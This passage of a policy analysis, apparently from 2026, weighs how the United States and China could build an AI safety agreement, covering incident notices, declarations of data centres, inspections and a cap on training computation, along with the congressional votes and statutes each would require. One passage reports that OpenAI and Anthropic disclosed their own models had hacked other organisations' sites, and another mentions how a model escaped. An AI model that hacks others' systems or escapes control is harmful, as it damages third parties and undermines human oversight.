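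All three look like political commitments, and the governments have announced no way to verify them. A country hit by a cyberattack would at least know to ask about it through the incident channel, but a government could easily hide an accident that never spread beyond the laboratory.

Congress should receive the text establishing the incident channel under the reporting rules for significant nonbinding instruments, though the Pentagon's exemption from those rules might cover the military promise.

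### Who wants a stronger agreement

On 23 September, the day before the planned start of the Washington summit, 17 Democratic senators asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with China on how companies develop, test and use the most advanced models. They called for "technological verification of any agreed upon terms" in their letter, which is quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. They also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in developing advanced AI, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). They pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on ways to verify nuclear arms limits despite their differences. A "formal agreement" could take any binding form, from a treaty to a sole executive agreement.

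Trump has shown little interest. That month he told the United Nations that he rejected limits on developing AI, which he considered critical to American technological superiority, according to *Politico* (2026), the Greek news site Enikos' account of Politico's reporting. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) recounts that, after agreeing to the incident channel, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

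Bessent gave a different reason on 8 September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If that is the real objection, a verified Chinese pause would resolve it. Verification would not resolve Trump's objection, because a mutual pause would restrain the United States even if China complied fully.

Democrats won control of the Senate in November, but a treaty, or a statute approving an agreement, would still need Republican votes. Democrats gained four seats, for a majority of at least 51 to 49, according to Scripps News' *Democrats win control of U.S. Senate, reclaiming majority from Republicans* (2026). If they hold 51 seats and all vote in favour, a treaty would need 16 Republican votes, three more than New START received in 2010, and a statute would need nine to end a filibuster. Only 17 Democrats signed the September letter, so even the party's full support is uncertain.

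Trump also remains president until January 2029, and Congress cannot conclude an agreement without him.

Some Republicans oppose arms control for AI altogether. Jim Banks, a senator from Indiana, told the administration in May that such proposals did not account for China's record of breaking its commitments or the difficulty of monitoring AI. In his letter, published by his office in *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight* (2026), he argues instead that a policy is worth asking China to adopt if security concerns would justify the United States in adopting it alone, even knowing that China might cheat.

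A mutual pause would probably fail Banks's test, since few of its American supporters want to stop while China continues. Sharing research on how to keep AI systems under control might pass it, because the United States could benefit from safer Chinese models even if China published nothing in return.

### What the proposals would require

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is by far the most demanding proposal. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training, prohibit dangerous research, track AI chips and check how they were used. The proposal acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. If a president submitted the agreement as a treaty, Congress would have to pass legislation in addition to the Senate's vote, because the Senate's consent alone would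 not make private companies stop training large models.

Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked for less, in the weeks before the September summit. It wanted the two governments to:

- set up an emergency channel
- define which AI dangers are a "genuine security threat" and which are only commercial competition
- start a working group on "pacing", meaning deliberately slowing the development of the most advanced AI
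- declare that both countries should publish their research on controlling AI
- issue a joint presidential statement about the risk of losing control of AI

The summit produced the channel and a date for further talks. The think tank did not expect a treaty, and a president could do everything on its list without a vote in Congress.

MacCarthy and Schonander want technical experts to compare how they test models and reduce risks, with each country acting on its own judgement and no negotiation between governments. As a warning, they cite the May 2024 talks in Geneva, where American technical experts met Chinese political and foreign policy officials and the discussion drifted into trade disputes. Their approach avoids the ratification problem, but it produces no promise that an inspector could check.

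Before the September talks, a post by China's state broadcaster, China Central Television, said that Washington must first prove that any rules are "equally effective against its own companies", and suggested third-party audits. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has mostly met this condition. That seems generous, since the federal testing framework is voluntary and unpublished, and the Illinois law that the think tank cites will not require independent audits until January 2028. A federal statute would be much better evidence that the rules apply to American companies.

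### A four-part agreement with China

Suppose the United States and China each promised to do four things:

1. Notify the other of serious AI incidents.
2. Declare every computing site above an agreed size.
3. Admit the other's inspectors to private data centres ten times a year.
4. Stop anyone in the country from using more than an agreed amount of computation to train a single model.

The authority the president needs would depend on the promise. In the table, "218 and 60" means a majority of the full House and enough senators to end a filibuster.

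| Promise | Weakest instrument that would suffice | New statute | Votes in Congress | What a new president could undo at once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incident notices | Political commitment | Only to make companies report incidents | None, or 218 and 60 with compulsory reporting | Stop sending notices |
| Site declarations | Political commitment, for sites the government knows about or owners volunteer | Needed for a reliable, complete list | None for a partial list; 218 and 60 for a complete one | Stop updating the list |
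| Visits | Political commitment, if owners and tenants consent | Needed if they refuse | None with consent; 218 and 60 without it | Stop admitting inspectors |
| Training cap | Congressional-executive agreement | Needed to bind private companies | 218 and 60 | Give notice of withdrawal, but not repeal the statute |

*Incident notices* are the easiest, because a president can tell another government about a dangerous event as part of ordinary diplomacy. Finding out about the event is harder, because the companies usually know first. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that their own models had hacked other organisations' sites, but no federal statute makes every developer report such incidents. The Trade Secrets Act also makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose companies' confidential business information without legal authority, so a notice to Beijing might have to leave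 out how a model escaped.

*Declarations* would partly record what China can already see. Large data centres are visible from space, and their owners need building permits and power connections. The number of chips inside is much harder to find out. Biden's AI order, since revoked, used the Defense Production Act to call for reports on very large computing clusters, including their location and total computing power. A future president could try the same method, but using the act to collect information to give to China is very different from using it to support American defence.

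The visits themselves could begin under a political commitment if the companies volunteered. China might reasonably want a binding right of access, like the one Russia had at American uranium plants. A president could grant that right by executive agreement and cite the uranium deal as precedent. But the courts have never tested whether such an agreement can be enforced against an unwilling company, and it would not give officials a warrant. Under either instrument, the government would need the cooperation of both the site's owner and its tenant to keep its promise.

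The *training cap* would need an act of Congress to bind companies. On his own, the president could tell federal agencies not to exceed it and ask companies to comply voluntarily, but he could not penalise a company that refused. Competitors that agreed among themselves to hold back their products might also violate antitrust law, unless Congress had exempted them. Sending the cap to the Senate as a treaty would raise the number of senators needed to 67, and Congress would still have to pass a statute.

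The cap is also the hardest promise to verify. Inspectors could estimate the most training a site could have done with

C = N × r × u × t

where N is the number of chips, r is how many operations each can perform per second, u is the fraction of that speed the site achieves in practice, and t is the time in seconds. For example, 100,000 chips capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 40 per cent of that speed for 100 days, would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations.

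Inspectors could not determine from that figure whether the company had broken the cap. The company might have used the chips to answer users' questions for most of those 100 days, or it might have trained the same model at two sites. Inspectors would need records of how the chips were used, which are the records a company would most want to keep from a foreign government.

Congress could decide how much of this arrangement a new president could undo. If the cap applied only while the agreement was in force, the president could end both by giving notice. If the cap were an independent rule, American companies would still have to obey it after the United States left the agreement, even if Chinese companies did not. Few members would vote for that. The likely compromise is a statute that lapses if China stops complying, and Congress would then have to specify who decides whether that has happened.

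### Would a cap on computing count as arms control?

The 1961 arms control statute requires a treaty or new legislation for militarily significant limits on American forces or armaments. No court has decided whether the statute covers limits on AI.

The answer probably depends on whose AI the agreement limits. A cap that applied only to commercial models, and left the armed forces free to train any model, would be hard to describe as a limit on American armaments. A data centre that runs commercial models is not a weapon, even though someone could use those models for a cyberattack. A cap on models that the Pentagon trains to select targets would almost certainly count as a limit on armaments if it was low enough to affect what the armed forces could do.

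A general cap is harder to classify because the military buys commercial models, so a limit on what American companies may build also limits what the Pentagon can buy. Supporters of a lighter route than a treaty could answer that many economic rules affect military purchases without becoming arms control. But a president who defended the cap as a way to avoid an AI arms race would give the other side its best argument for treating it as arms control. Banks has already compared AI's potential effect on world politics to that of atomic weapons, and the 17 senators used nuclear negotiations as their model.

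The dispute has limited practical importance because the president would need a new statute to impose the cap on private companies anyway. Congress could authorise the agreement in the same act, which would satisfy the arms control statute. Officials could also argue, as Jimmy Carter's administration did in 1977, that the arms control statute does not cover political commitments. They could use the same argument for the November 2026 promise about military AI, whatever that promise turns out to cover.

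The statute would matter most if a president tried to make a binding promise about the armed forces' own AI without going to Congress. As commander in chief, he could order the Pentagon to stay below a cap, but the statute is strong evidence that he could not bind his successors to that cap by executive agreement.

A statute would still leave a political problem, because senators who think arms limits belong in treaties could filibuster the bill.

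### The case for starting without Congress

The most obvious advantage of political commitments is speed. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI, and by September they had settled on an incident channel. After the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress took 18 months to pass the statute that let inspectors into American plants. This comparison overstates the advantage, though, because the two governments moved quickly partly by leaving open what the channel was for.

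Officials can also revise a political commitment as circumstances change. Developers keep finding ways to get better models from the same amount of computation, so a cap on computation that seems strict one year could be too loose the next. Two governments could lower a nonbinding cap through an exchange of letters. Congress could allow similar flexibility by letting an agency adjust the cap within limits, but it would first have to agree on those limits.

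The third argument is that inspectors learn something on the first visit, even if there is never a second. They could count chips, examine the power supply and see whether the site matched its declaration. If the agreement collapsed a year later, both governments would keep that knowledge. This is a good argument for visits meant to check a declaration, but a much weaker one for a training cap, because what a company did with its chips in March is poor evidence of what it will do in October.

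Some American companies might cooperate. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in 2026 urging the government to support international efforts to pace AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Anthropic said it wanted a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" as soon as possible. Letting Chinese officials into a data centre would be a much bigger step than supporting that idea, and neither company had formally paused its own work.

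### The case against it

China would have to decide how much to rely on a promise from Trump that a new president could abandon after January 2029. If inspections began in early 2027, the two governments could count on about two years of them at most. Chinese officials have watched the United States leave the JCPOA and the Paris Agreement, so they would have good reason to offer less in return for a promise that might not last.

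The usual reply is to design the exchange so that neither side gives much before it receives something. If each country admits one inspection team in the same month, China can gain from that month's visit without trusting the next U.S. president. This works for notices, declarations and visits, but it works badly for a cap on training, because a developer that stops training for two years cannot recover the time if the other country quits and races ahead.

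Companies can also refuse access. Banks, who opposes ambitious deals with China, asked what would happen if a company declined to give even the American government information or access to its models "for financial or political reasons". A foreign government would have less to bargain with than the American government. If a company turned Chinese inspectors away, the United States might not have broken international law under a political commitment, but China would probably still close its own sites in response.

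Negotiators could reduce that risk by promising a number of visits without naming the sites, and letting willing companies fill the quota. The serious drawback is that inspectors would see the data centres of companies with nothing to hide, while a company that wanted to exceed the cap could stay out. Voluntary visits would be enough for a trial, but they could not show that the whole country was complying.

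The strongest objection is that a president can stop future visits but cannot take back what inspectors have already learned, such as the layout of a data centre or a weakness in its security. If model weights leaked, compensation would at best repay the company. It would not restore the American lead, which Bessent described in November as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

Restricting the first visits would limit the damage. Inspectors could count sealed racks without touching the machines, use only instruments that both governments had examined, and hand over their notes for checking before they flew home. The Russian monitors in Ohio worked under similar restrictions. Inspectors could learn enough that way to check a declaration of chips, but probably not enough to verify a cap on training.

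China also has secrets to protect, so it has good reason to resist full declarations even if it trusts the United States to keep its word. In the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips and extended them to overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. A complete declaration would help American officials see where those restrictions had failed.

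On balance, the lighter route is good enough for incident notices and worth trying for a small number of voluntary visits. It is a poor basis for a training cap, which needs legal force against unwilling companies and has to last long enough for both countries to risk holding back.

### From political commitment to statute

A president could use the lighter instruments first and ask Congress for legal powers before the promises became expensive to keep:

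1. The two governments agree on which AI incidents require a notice and what the notice must contain.
2. Each declares the sites that the other can already see, and both hold trial visits at sites run by the government or volunteers. Inspectors count chips and go no further.
3. Congress requires companies to report large computing sites and serious incidents, and creates a warrant procedure for inspections, with rules on secrecy and compensation.
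4. Congress approves the training cap, which takes effect only when China has adopted an equivalent law and both countries can check compliance.

The first two steps need no vote and would give Congress evidence about what inspectors see and which company secrets need protection. The 1988 nuclear test experiment is a precedent for trying out inspection methods first, but the governments involved had already agreed on most of the limits they wanted to check, while the United States and China have not agreed on any.

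The third step has the best chance of attracting votes from both parties, because it would be useful even without China. Banks asked the administration when companies should have to report dangerous incidents and provide their models for evaluation. Five Democratic senators argued in August that evaluating the most advanced models "requires a statutory framework", according to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Schiff's office. Congress could give American inspectors a right of entry for domestic safety reasons, then decide separately whether foreign inspectors could accompany them. A domestic law would also help meet China's demand that the rules bind American companies.

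A staged plan can stall, because once the two presidents have announced a channel and a few visits, they may feel less pressure to ask Congress for anything difficult. The JCPOA's negotiators postponed their hardest request to Congress, and the United States left the deal long before that request was due. An AI agreement would be safer if compulsory visits and any limits on training began only after both countries had passed the necessary laws.
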